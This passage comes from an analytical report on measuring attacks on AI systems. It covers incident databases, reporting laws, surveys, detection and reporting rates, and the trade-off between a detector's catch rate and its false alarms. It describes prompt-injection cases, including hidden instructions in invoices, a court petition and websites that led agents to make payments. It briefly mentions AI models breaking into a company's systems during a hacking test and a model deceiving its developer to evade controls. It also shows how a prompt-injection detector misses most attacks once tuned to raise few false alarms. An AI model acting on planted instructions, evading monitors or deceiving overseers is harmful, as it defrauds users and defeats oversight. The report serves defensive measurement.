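Vague wording is part of the difficulty. On one scale in the AI Incident Database, harm is negligible if it is a minor inconvenience or expense that someone can easily remedy, and moderate if people were injured, nearly injured or "materially affected" in their finances. A bank customer's three-week wait for her £240 could be graded either way. An attack may also cause several kinds of moderate harm. Gomez and colleagues describe two cases that scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but no higher in any, because the scale's descriptions of each level didn't fit harms such as psychological distress. The scale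 also had no way to combine scores across categories.

DORA's thresholds are easier to apply because they are numbers. Gomez and colleagues list several, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, effects in two or more EU countries, and a financial impact above €100,000. The result still depends on what counts as one incident. Five hundred refunds of £240 would each be trivial, but if a firm has to add them together because they share a cause, they become one incident worth £120,000, which is over the financial threshold.

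### What the public databases contain

Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had passed 1,800 by November 2026. The database's *Large language model developers* lists Incident 1836, in which the US National Security Agency disrupted its own classified network while patching flaws, reportedly because of AI-assisted security research. That incident did not involve an attack on an AI system. The numbers are also only a rough guide to the database's size, because editors merge duplicate records.

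Most AIID incidents are of other kinds. The database logged 346 cases in 2025, according to TechRound (2026), and 179 of those were deepfakes. Among the 148 that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, only three are clearly attacks on AI systems, to judge by their titles:

- Someone hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, apparently to manipulate an AI system called Galileu.
- Attackers took over well-known Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot.
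- A user of X sent a prompt in Morse code that got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

Three out of 148 is 2%. A fourth case is arguable. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models. This could count as an attack on AI infrastructure, but it is at least as much an attack carried out by AI.

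An older snapshot of the AI Incident Database (AIID) gives a higher figure. Software classified 76 of its 988 incidents (8%) under "privacy and security", one of seven risk domains. That domain includes leaks with no attacker, so 8% is too high, although the software may have put some attacks under "malicious actors" instead. A reasonable guess is that between 2% and 8% of AIID incidents are attacks on AI systems. The total number of reported AI incidents could therefore rise by half in a year even if such attacks stopped completely.

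The OECD's monitor is about ten times as large, with more than 17,000 incidents and hazards by September 2026, according to the OECD. People select the AIID's incidents, whereas the monitor is automatic. It starts from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model removes events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD gives two different averages, around 10 and around 30 incidents and hazards a day, which would be about 3,700 or 11,000 a year.

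The entries vary greatly in what they represent. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) is one entry covering two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. In both, hidden text on malicious websites led AI agents to make unauthorised payments, and the number of victims is unknown. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) is also one entry, but is based on a report that 32% of organisations had breaches involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. It does not describe a particular event, and AIID editors would normally file such a statistic as an issue.

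The OECD hasn't made it easy to separate attacks from accidents. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a contribution to the OECD's site, distinguishes incidents caused by an attacker from accidental ones and argues that the OECD's reporting framework lacks the information security teams need. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts entries in the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes, including cyberattacks. A theme with that name could easily include attacks in which criminals used AI against ordinary targets.

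Neither database has a good denominator. The OECD divides incidents by all news events about AI, and by that measure incidents have become less common, even though media attention to them seems to have grown. News volume is a poor measure of exposure, because more stories about AI companies' share prices would lower the incident rate without making anyone safer.

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains two collections specifically about security. The first is ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new case studies and 45 new techniques from a phase of work that ended with the April 2026 updates. Nearly all ATLAS case studies are about attacks on AI systems, but some describe exercises by researchers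 instead of real attacks. MITRE chooses cases for what defenders can learn from them, so the number of new cases is a poor indicator of how many attacks took place.

The second is AI Incident Sharing, which MITRE launched in September 2024 and modelled on its schemes for software flaws and aviation safety. Anyone can submit an incident, and a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data (MITRE, 2024). Companies may be willing to share events there that they would never publish, but outsiders can't count or check the records.

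Vulnerability records count flaws rather than attacks. The standard public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each known software flaw one identifier, however often attackers exploit it. The records are still useful for a KRI because they describe conditions that make attacks more likely. Woo, of Orca Security, reports on data from more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Of the organisations that deployed AI software packages, 81% had at least one known vulnerability in those packages. The figure comes from scans of working systems, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but Orca's customers may not be typical.

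Even a small, hand-picked list can mix attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI. The security organisation OWASP listed eight major incidents between 1 January and 11 April 2026, according to Claw Times (2026). In one of them, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help them breach Mexican government agencies.

### Events that the law makes companies report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report certain incidents, regardless of how the companies themselves count incidents. Gomez and colleagues find that both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, which excludes many successful attacks.

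The AI Act defines four kinds of "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues consider the third kind a partial exception to the requirement that harm occur. It might apply if a planted instruction made a bank's assistant release customers' data. But a developer would first have to list all the relevant legal obligations, decide what infringes each one, and find a sign of each infringement in its own logs.

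SB 53 applies to developers of the most capable models and uses the term "critical safety incident". Under the definition that Gomez and colleagues examine, the theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death, injury or property damage. Other parts of the law use thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, which is serious but isn't an outside attack.

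Most of the attacks in this report's definitions therefore fall outside both laws when they first happen. 

A thief can copy a model's weights and keep them for a year before doing anything harmful. A competitor can extract a model's abilities through millions of queries without injuring anyone. An engineer may find poisoned training data before the model reaches a customer. The bank's four refunds total £960, far below any threshold, and SB 53 does not provide for adding small incidents together.

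Gomez and colleagues propose a system with eight criteria, under which theft of model weights would call for immediate escalation even without known harm. In a trial on ten cases, the system escalated a data poisoning case that involved several AI agents. It issued a lower-level alert for an exposed database on a platform for agents, where little harm had occurred but much worse was possible. Because Gomez and colleagues both chose the cases and designed the criteria, the trial shows that the rules can work but is weak evidence that they would work on other cases.

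The reporting deadlines range from a day to about two weeks. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they learn of it, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also mentions the theft of model weights, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident seems to leave out. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets 72 hours.

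California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's was due to follow on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so companies should check the current date.

### Surveys of how common incidents are

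Most claims about how many organisations have had an AI security incident come from surveys, often by companies that sell security products. One widely repeated figure, from DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook* (2026), is that 78% of organisations have had an AI-related security incident or found a vulnerability. DigiCert sells digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity. It commissioned the online survey of 1,001 IT and security decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Australia in May 2026.

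Because of the word "or", the 78% includes both a company that found an outdated library in its chatbot software and replaced it the same afternoon and a company that lost its customer database. DigiCert publishes only the combined figure and gives no time limit for it. The term "AI-related" is also broad. When DigiCert's field chief technology officer, Mike Nelson, described the incidents to TechBuzz (2026), one of his categories was employees entering sensitive company information into AI tools, a real problem that can happen without an attacker.

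Sampling error is the smallest of the problems. If the 1,001 respondents were a random sample, it would be about 3 percentage points either way, whereas changing the question can shift the result by 50 points or more.

Petri's *80% of Organizations Reported AI or Cybersecurity Incidents in The Past Year* describes a different survey that also produced "four out of five". The survey, by the data-security company Kiteworks, includes ordinary cybersecurity incidents in that total. Since 74% of organisations had at least one security incident of some kind, most of the 80% would be counted even if nobody used AI. FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* also reports a figure of 78%, from a survey of 536 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. This is the share of organisations with confirmed or suspected attacks made with AI, so it could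 include a firm whose finance director got a call from a cloned voice, even if the firm ran no AI system of its own.

The lowest figure comes from IBM's annual study of data breaches, in which roughly one in five organisations reported an attack on AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). The Ponemon Institute did the research at 602 companies (Joos, 2026). The study recruits companies that have had a data breach, so the figure can't be read as a share of all companies. If 30% of companies had a breach in a year, one in five of those would be 6% of all companies. In another IBM survey, 61% of leaders said their organisation's "AI models, assets, or data" had been compromised. That description is much wider and has no time limit.

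Three more surveys report figures between 65% and 90%. *Most firms hit by AI security incidents, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey of 750 enterprise leaders by the software company AvePoint. Kroll, a risk consultancy, asked about a two-year period instead of one year. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* describes a survey by FusionAuth, which sells login software, that asked separately about near misses.

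| Survey | What a "yes" covers | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvePoint | An AI-related security incident | One year | 88.4% |
| DigiCert | An AI-related security incident, or a vulnerability that the organisation found | No limit stated | 78% |
| SANS Institute | A confirmed or suspected attack made with AI | One year | 78% |
| Kroll | A security incident involving AI applications or models | Two years | 76% |
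| FusionAuth | A confirmed incident related to AI and identity | One year | 65%, and another 23% had a near miss |
| Kiteworks | An AI-related security event, among companies that use AI | One year | 64% |
| IBM, survey of leaders | Compromised AI models, assets or data | No limit stated | 61% |
| IBM, breach study | An attack on AI models or applications, among companies with a breach | The breaches studied | About 20% |

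Some of these differences can be roughly adjusted for. If every organisation had the same chance of an incident each year, and one year didn't affect the next, Kroll's 76% over two years would correspond to 51% in one year, because 49% would avoid an incident each year and 0.49 × 0.49 is about 24%, the share that avoided one in both years. In practice some organisations are hit repeatedly, so the one-year figure is probably between 51% and 76%. Adding FusionAuth's near misses to its incidents gives 88%, almost the same as AvePoint's figure, though that may be a coincidence. DigiCert's figure can't be adjusted in this way because it combines incidents with vulnerabilities.

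A "no" answer is also uncertain, because some organisations don't know whether they have had a breach. According to Business Journal Daily, 31% of organisations in a security company's 2026 threat report couldn't say whether they had had an AI breach in the past year.

Even a perfectly worded survey of this type would be hard to use for tracking trends, because it counts organisations, and a company with one compromise answers yes just as a company with 5,000 does. The share answering yes also grows as companies adopt more AI. Suppose each AI system has a 5% chance of a compromise in a year, independently of the others. A company with one system then has a 5% chance of answering yes, a company with four has 19%, and a company with ten has 40%. In DigiCert's survey, 75% of organisations had deployed four or more AI-powered systems in the previous six months. At that pace, the share of organisations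 with an incident could double within a few years even if each system remained as safe as before. To distinguish wider AI use from a change in the safety of each system, a survey would have to collect the number of systems each organisation runs and the number that attackers compromised.

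## What incident counts miss and how to estimate it

A compromise gets into the bank's figures only if someone detects it and then reports it. On average:

recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of reporting

Detection here means any way of finding out, including a customer's phone call, and reporting means that the case reaches the register. Better detection can raise the number of recorded compromises even when fewer occur. Suppose the true number at the bank fell from 100 last year to 80 this year, a new monitor raised the chance of detection from 20% to 60%, and staff reported everything they detected. The register would then show 100 × 0.2 = 20 cases last year and 80 × 0.6 = 48 this year. The board would probably conclude from this 140% increase that attacks had more than doubled, even though the bank was safer.

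Changes in reporting can hide a problem just as easily. If the bank tied managers' bonuses to a low count and staff began reporting only half of what they found, the register would show 24 compromises next year even if nothing else changed.

An analyst who knows both years' detection rates can estimate the true number of compromises by dividing each year's recorded cases by that year's rate. This year, that gives 48 ÷ 0.6 = 80. Using last year's 20% would give 240. Even with the right rate, the estimate varies by chance. With 80 true compromises and 60% detection, the register will usually contain between 39 and 57 cases, which gives estimates from about 66 to 94. With 100 true compromises and 20% detection, the estimates would usually range from about 61 to 139, so poor detection makes even a correctly adjusted figure imprecise.

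Some errors in public databases raise the count instead. The OECD's monitor, for example, enters long-running stories more than once, and according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), this is likely to have a real effect on its totals.

### Software flaws in 2026

Records of ordinary software flaws show a similar effect on a large scale. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German IT site, reports that VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. A separate count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches for flaws. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, also mentions structural changes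 in reporting.

A KRI based on such totals would have caused alarm in the autumn. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites figures from Cisco's Talos unit showing that Microsoft's monthly release averaged about 100 flaws before June and reached 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October ones.

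VulnCheck's main indicator is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period, divided by the number published in that period. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calculated 1.4% for the first half of 2026, and the figure was still about 1.4% in November. The figure for the first half of 2025 was 1.9%, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, 14 (1.3%) were known to be exploited.

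The number of exploited flaws still rises if their share of a rapidly growing total stays steady. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited flaws to its catalogue in 2025 and 1,363 in 2026 by mid-November, 54% more with seven weeks left. Only 495 came in the first half of 2026. If the first-half and mid-November totals were counted the same way, the monthly pace since July has been more than twice that of the first half, although some of the later entries may describe older attacks.

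The share also falls automatically when publication speeds up, because attackers need time to exploit a new flaw. In the first half of 2026, the median exploited flaw entered VulnCheck's catalogue 80 days after publication. Garrity thinks it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up.

Other counts also show that exploited flaws have risen more slowly than published ones, but the size of the rise differs between counts. Talos found 105% more published flaws than a year earlier and 37% more additions to the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

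These counts also depend on detection and reporting. Garrity links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to a decision by several security companies to assign many more CVE identifiers to flaws in WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites. Earlier attacks on flaws without an identifier wouldn't appear in this kind of count. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's catalogue gained 28 exploited flaws in AI products, such as tools for building agents. The true number is probably higher, since these products are new and few people are watching for attacks on them.

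### What a count of zero shows

A month without a recorded compromise is stronger evidence of a low compromise rate when there were many sessions and compromises are likely to be detected. If n is the number of sessions, r the true compromise rate per session, and d the chance that a compromise is entered in the register, the expected number of records is n × r × d. If compromises are independent, the chance of recording none is e^(−n × r × d).

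The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a zero would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−n × r × d) equal to 0.05 gives n × r × d = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is

r ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

With perfect detection, a count of zero in a million sessions therefore rules out rates above 3 per million at this level of confidence. If the bank detects only a fifth of compromises, the bound is 15 per million.

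Suppose the bank wants to claim that its true rate is below 2.0 per 100,000 sessions that used a tool, and it recorded no compromises in a month with 200,000 such sessions. With perfect detection, the upper bound is 1.5 per 100,000, which supports the claim. The bound rises to 2.5 at d = 0.6 and 7.5 at d = 0.2, so neither supports it. At d = 0.2, the bank would need 750,000 sessions without a recorded compromise, or nearly four months at the same volume.

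Multiplying the bound by n gives the largest plausible number of compromises, 3 ÷ d, which doesn't depend on traffic. If a supplier reports no incidents in ten million sessions but would notice only one compromise in a hundred, its record is compatible with as many as 300 compromises. A supplier that doesn't know its d can't offer any bound.

The formula sets the upper limit too low if attackers repeat themselves. If every attacker who gets in does so exactly twice, a million clean sessions with perfect detection rule out only rates above 6 compromises per million sessions. Last month's clean record is also weak evidence about attack techniques that haven't been invented yet.

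### Estimating unseen cases from two channels

The bank can estimate how many compromises it missed by comparing the results of two ways of finding them. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that in another year the bank's monitor finds 40 compromises, while customers' complaints lead staff to 25, including 10 that the monitor also found. The complaints revealed a quarter of the monitor's cases. If they also revealed a quarter of all cases, the 25 are a quarter of the total, which is 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100. The bank knows of 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 cases, so about 45 remain undiscovered. This is a rough estimate, because the overlap could easily have been 7 or 13 by chance, which would give totals of 143 or 77.

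The calculation assumes that the two channels are independent, so that a case the monitor finds is no more likely than any other to lead to a complaint. This is probably false for the bank, since a £2,000 refund to a stranger is more likely than a £5 one both to set off the monitor and to lead to a complaint. When both channels detect the same easy cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, where neither channel can detect data leaks, the estimate of 100 would cover only refunds and would be the same whether there had been no leaks or 300.

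The estimate can also be too high if staff discard complaints about cases the monitor has already flagged, because the recorded overlap will then be too small. Poor matching has the same effect. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software listed 2 duplicates on 8 September and 1,670 on 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). An estimate based on September's overlap would have been far too high. VulnCheck attributes the increase to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so part of the increase may only reflect when someone checked for duplicates.

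VulnCheck's data on exploited flaws contain a real overlap of this kind. Its decoy machines, which are set up to attract attackers, recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws from the first half of 2026, and CISA's list included only 12 of those 61. If the two sources were independent, CISA's list would contain about a fifth of all exploited flaws. They probably aren't, because widespread attacks are more likely both to reach a decoy and to come to CISA's attention, so a fifth is too high unless the decoys mostly attract attacks on products that CISA has less reason to list.

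No large study in the literature appears to have applied the method to attacks on AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using the method on incomplete logs of AI agents, but all its data are synthetic. It cites work on software inspections, where engineers have long used the same idea to estimate how many faults reviewers missed.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies the method to migrant deaths and estimates that records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths. The share of deaths is higher because large disasters are more likely to be recorded. If the bank's register is also more likely to include large losses, its average loss per compromise is too high, and multiplying that average by the estimated total number of compromises would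 overstate the bank's losses.

### Planting attacks to measure detection

A more direct way to estimate d is to stage compromises and see how many reach the register. Without telling the analysts, the bank's testers could send the assistant invoices with hidden text requesting a small refund to an account the bank controls. If 50 of these attacks succeed and 30 of those reach the register, the estimate is 60%. This covers both detection and reporting inside the bank, since a case that an analyst notices but never writes down counts as a miss.

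Only the planted attacks that succeed should count. The assistant may ignore the clumsiest instructions, and those may also be the easiest for a monitor to flag, so including failed attempts could overstate how well the bank notices compromises. Staff also have to remove the planted cases from the register before anyone calculates the compromise rate.

Fifty tests leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 50 runs from about 46% to 72%, so a year with 48 recorded compromises could have had between 67 and 104 real ones.

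The bigger weakness is that testers plant attacks they know about, and the engineers who built the monitor have probably read the same papers. Suppose half of real compromises use familiar tricks, of which the bank catches 60%, and half use new ones, of which it catches 10%. Then the true d is 35%, and 48 records correspond to about 137 compromises instead of 80. So it seems safer to treat the planted figure as an upper limit on d, and the resulting estimate of compromises as a lower limit.

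Planted attacks are more useful for following a trend. If the bank runs comparable tests each quarter and the catch rate rises from 20% to 60%, the board has good reason to expect more recorded incidents. The bank should keep some tests secret from the engineers, who could otherwise tune the monitor to them.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct counts from the AI Incident Database with other public data. Its model estimates when incidents happened from the dates of the reports, divides the counts by a measure of use, and includes Google search volume so that a burst of publicity doesn't look like a rise in harm. For self-driving cars, the measure of use is autonomous miles driven in California, which seems reasonable. For deepfakes, it is based on how many people have starred the main open-source projects on GitHub. Stars measure popularity among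 programmers, who may not be the people making deepfakes. Search volume is also a questionable correction, because it rises after real incidents too.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, makes no such correction. It warns that its counts depend on who publishes (one independent research site supplied more records than any other source) and do not estimate how common failures are.

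### Why organisations don't report AI incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the few large-scale figures on what companies disclose. It covers 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident. The company reported the incident in a filing in only 33 of these cases (1.7%). In half of the 1,901 cases, the company's filings did not mention even the type of risk, before or after the incident.

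Disclosure was better when a system failed, made an error or came under attack. Companies never disclosed the risk type in 33% of these cases, or in 19% of those from 2024 to 2026. But naming a type of risk is much easier than admitting to an incident. In its January 2026 filing, Meta mentions prompt injection as something that could happen, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta added AI agents to its risks without acknowledging that the risk had materialised.

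The 1.7% can't be used as the chance of reporting in the formula. All 1,901 incidents were already public, so the study leaves out those that companies kept secret. US law also requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, which excludes a £240 refund. Five very large companies account for 76% of the incidents, and for them even a serious failure may be small relative to revenue.

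One reason companies don't report incidents is legal liability. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, and it expects the same for AI. Another reason is reputation. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) argues that public scrutiny and hype make an "AI failure" especially embarrassing to admit. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observed that developers' default incentive is to report mainly good results.

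Often there is also no duty to report incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 records on serious-incident reporting. Of these, 27 describe a provision that requires or recommends reporting, and 78 confirm that there is none. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions across the AI governance areas studied, but only two on incident reporting.

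Even willing employees may not know what to report. *When technology is not enough* (2025) describes interviews at one industrial organisation, where most participants said they would feel comfortable reporting security incidents. But most mainly knew how to report phishing emails, and were unsure how to report anything else or what was worth reporting. An AI assistant following instructions contained in an invoice would be even less familiar to them.

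This research explains why not every incident is reported, but it doesn't estimate the chance that one is. Much of it also borrows from other fields. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* draws on studies of cybersecurity and medicine because, according to the paper, barriers to reporting that are specific to AI remain underexplored. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) notes that most AI incident databases rely on media articles instead of reports from the organisations involved.

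Surveys can also undercount incidents, because respondents may not disclose them. *State of Security Awareness in the AM Industry* (2022), a survey about industrial 3D printing, reports that 5 of 55 respondents said their organisation had experienced a related cyber incident, but acknowledges that others may have chosen not to mention one.

### Mandatory and confidential reporting

A legal duty could make reporting more likely, and there is some evidence that publicity changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, which had fewer injuries after their operators had to include safety records in their filings for investors.

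They also cite a less encouraging case, in which companies' warnings about cybersecurity risks were once associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. Mine operators have to disclose events that have already happened, whereas a warning about possible risks is easy to copy from a competitor. A duty to report AI incidents should therefore cover events that have happened rather than possible risks.

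*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models how a duty to report incidents affects a company that sells AI systems. The company's extra incentive to reduce risk depends on the expected penalty multiplied by the chance that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in usable form. If penalties are the same, a law that catches 6% of incidents adds only a tenth of the direct incentive of one that catches 60%. The model is theoretical, but it gives a good reason to examine what share of incidents a country's reporting law covers, as well as whether the country has one.

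The model treats the share of compromises that companies detect as given, but a company may be able to lower it by monitoring less. Suppose a new reporting law raises the share of detected compromises that are reported from 50% to 90%, but companies respond by monitoring less, and detection falls from 60% to 30%. The regulator would then hear of 27% of all compromises, down from 30% before the law. Penalties for failing to monitor could help, but the regulator would have to inspect companies' monitoring.

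Confidential reporting is meant to remove the reasons people don't report incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that governments make voluntary, anonymised reporting easy and return useful analysis to those who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary schemes, require the removal of identifying details, and protect people from punishment for reporting.

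One objection to confidentiality is that it protects careless companies along with honest ones, and customers can't avoid a bank whose failures they never hear about. Another is that removing details makes reports less useful. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends categories broad enough to contain many reports each, so that readers can't identify a company. An entry for "prompt injection at a financial firm" would protect the bank, but other banks wouldn't learn from it to look for white text at the foot of invoices. The comparison with aviation also has limits, because a crash is hard to hide, whereas a company may not notice that someone has stolen a copy of its model.

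A mixed scheme seems the most promising. Companies would have to report defined events in confidence to an agency, which would publish totals and warnings about new techniques. The scheme would still need agreement on what the reports are for, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds lacking. That paper also suggests making some fields optional at first, since a company may not know early on how many users an incident harmed. Under any design, a regulator should expect more reports in the first year of a reporting duty, even if attackers' behavior has not changed.

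## Detection rates and false alarms

Companies that run AI systems often use detectors, programs that read each message or session and either flag it or let it pass. Suppose that 1,000 of the bank's 1,000,000 monthly sessions contain an attempted attack, successful or not. The bank's detector flags 900 of these and also 1% of the harmless sessions. Someone who knew the truth about every session could draw up this table:

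| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the detector flags. Here it is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. A manager who confuses precision with the false positive rate may hear "1% false positives" and expect 99 out of 100 alerts to be real, but at this bank about 92 out of 100 are false.

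Accuracy, the share of all sessions that the detector classifies correctly, is 99% here, which is lower than the 99.9% that a detector would achieve by never flagging anything.

### Why most alerts are false

Precision is low because harmless sessions outnumber attacks by 999 to 1. The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | All alerts | Precision |
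|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 1,899 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, the alerts in the first row would take about six people a month to review, and those in the second row would take about one person a month. Raising the detection rate improves precision much less than lowering the false positive rate does. With a 1% false positive rate, a detector that caught all 1,000 attacks would still have a precision of 9%. About half the alerts are real when the false positive rate equals the detection rate times the share of sessions with an attack. Here, that product is 0.09%.

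Precision also depends on how many attacks there are. If the number of attack sessions fell to 500 next month, the precision of a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would drop from 47% to 31%, even though the detector had not changed. A bank that uses precision as a KCI should therefore report the false positive rate next to it.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about ordinary computer networks. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so only 20 of the million records relate to an intrusion. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, a detector that caught only 70% would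 still have 58% real alarms. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do.

He acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the argument applies to any rare attack. He also believed that the person in charge would soon learn to ignore alarms if precision (which he called the "Bayesian detection rate") was low, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate them all.

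### The 685% rise in AI-related alerts

AI-related alerts in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alerts, rose 685% from February to June 2026, and 94.1% of them were noise. These widely circulated figures come from Fishbein's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), which appeared on 25 August on the site of Intezer, a company that sells automated sorting of alerts. Fishbein reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers, of which roughly 73,000 (0.43%) were AI-related. The Hacker News (2026) reprinted the article in September under the same title.

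Fishbein counted alerts triggered by AI tools and agents, mostly coding agents, rather than alerts about attacks on AI systems. The normal work of these coding agents resembles a break-in, for instance because they read stored passwords or open network tunnels. She used "noise" to mean legitimate activity that set off a detection rule written before such agents existed. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app, for example, set off a ransomware rule at several customers.

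She classed another 5.8% of the alerts as risks, meaning real exposures without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off. Only about 15 alerts, or 0.02%, were real attacks. None was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. The clearest attack was a phishing campaign that used the names of AI companies as bait.

The 685% rise in alerts is nearly eightfold, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from wider use of AI, because Intezer took on new customers during the period and Fishbein doesn't divide the alerts by the number of customers or agents. She also mentions an 18-fold rise over six months, which may include months before reporting was stable across regions. Both figures are useful for planning how many analysts to hire, but neither is a good KRI for attacks on AI.

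The 94.1% is a share of alerts, so it isn't a false positive rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of harmless actions the agents took, which must be far larger than 73,000. Precision was 0.02% if only attacks count as real, or about 6% if exposures do too. The detection rate is unknown, because an attack that set off no alert isn't among the 16.9 million. The bank's fraudulent refund might well be missing from such data. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an attacker manipulates a chatbot, network records can show just another successful request.

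### Setting the threshold

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. As Axelsson noted, a detector that flags everything has a detection rate and a false positive rate of 100%. If a supplier advertises a 99% detection rate, the bank therefore also needs the false positive rate to judge the detector.

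Reducing a detector's false alarms can sharply reduce the share of attacks it catches. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran PIGuard, a free prompt-injection detector, on the outputs of an agent's tools, such as emails and calendar entries, some of which contained planted instructions. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the planted instructions but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the planted instructions.

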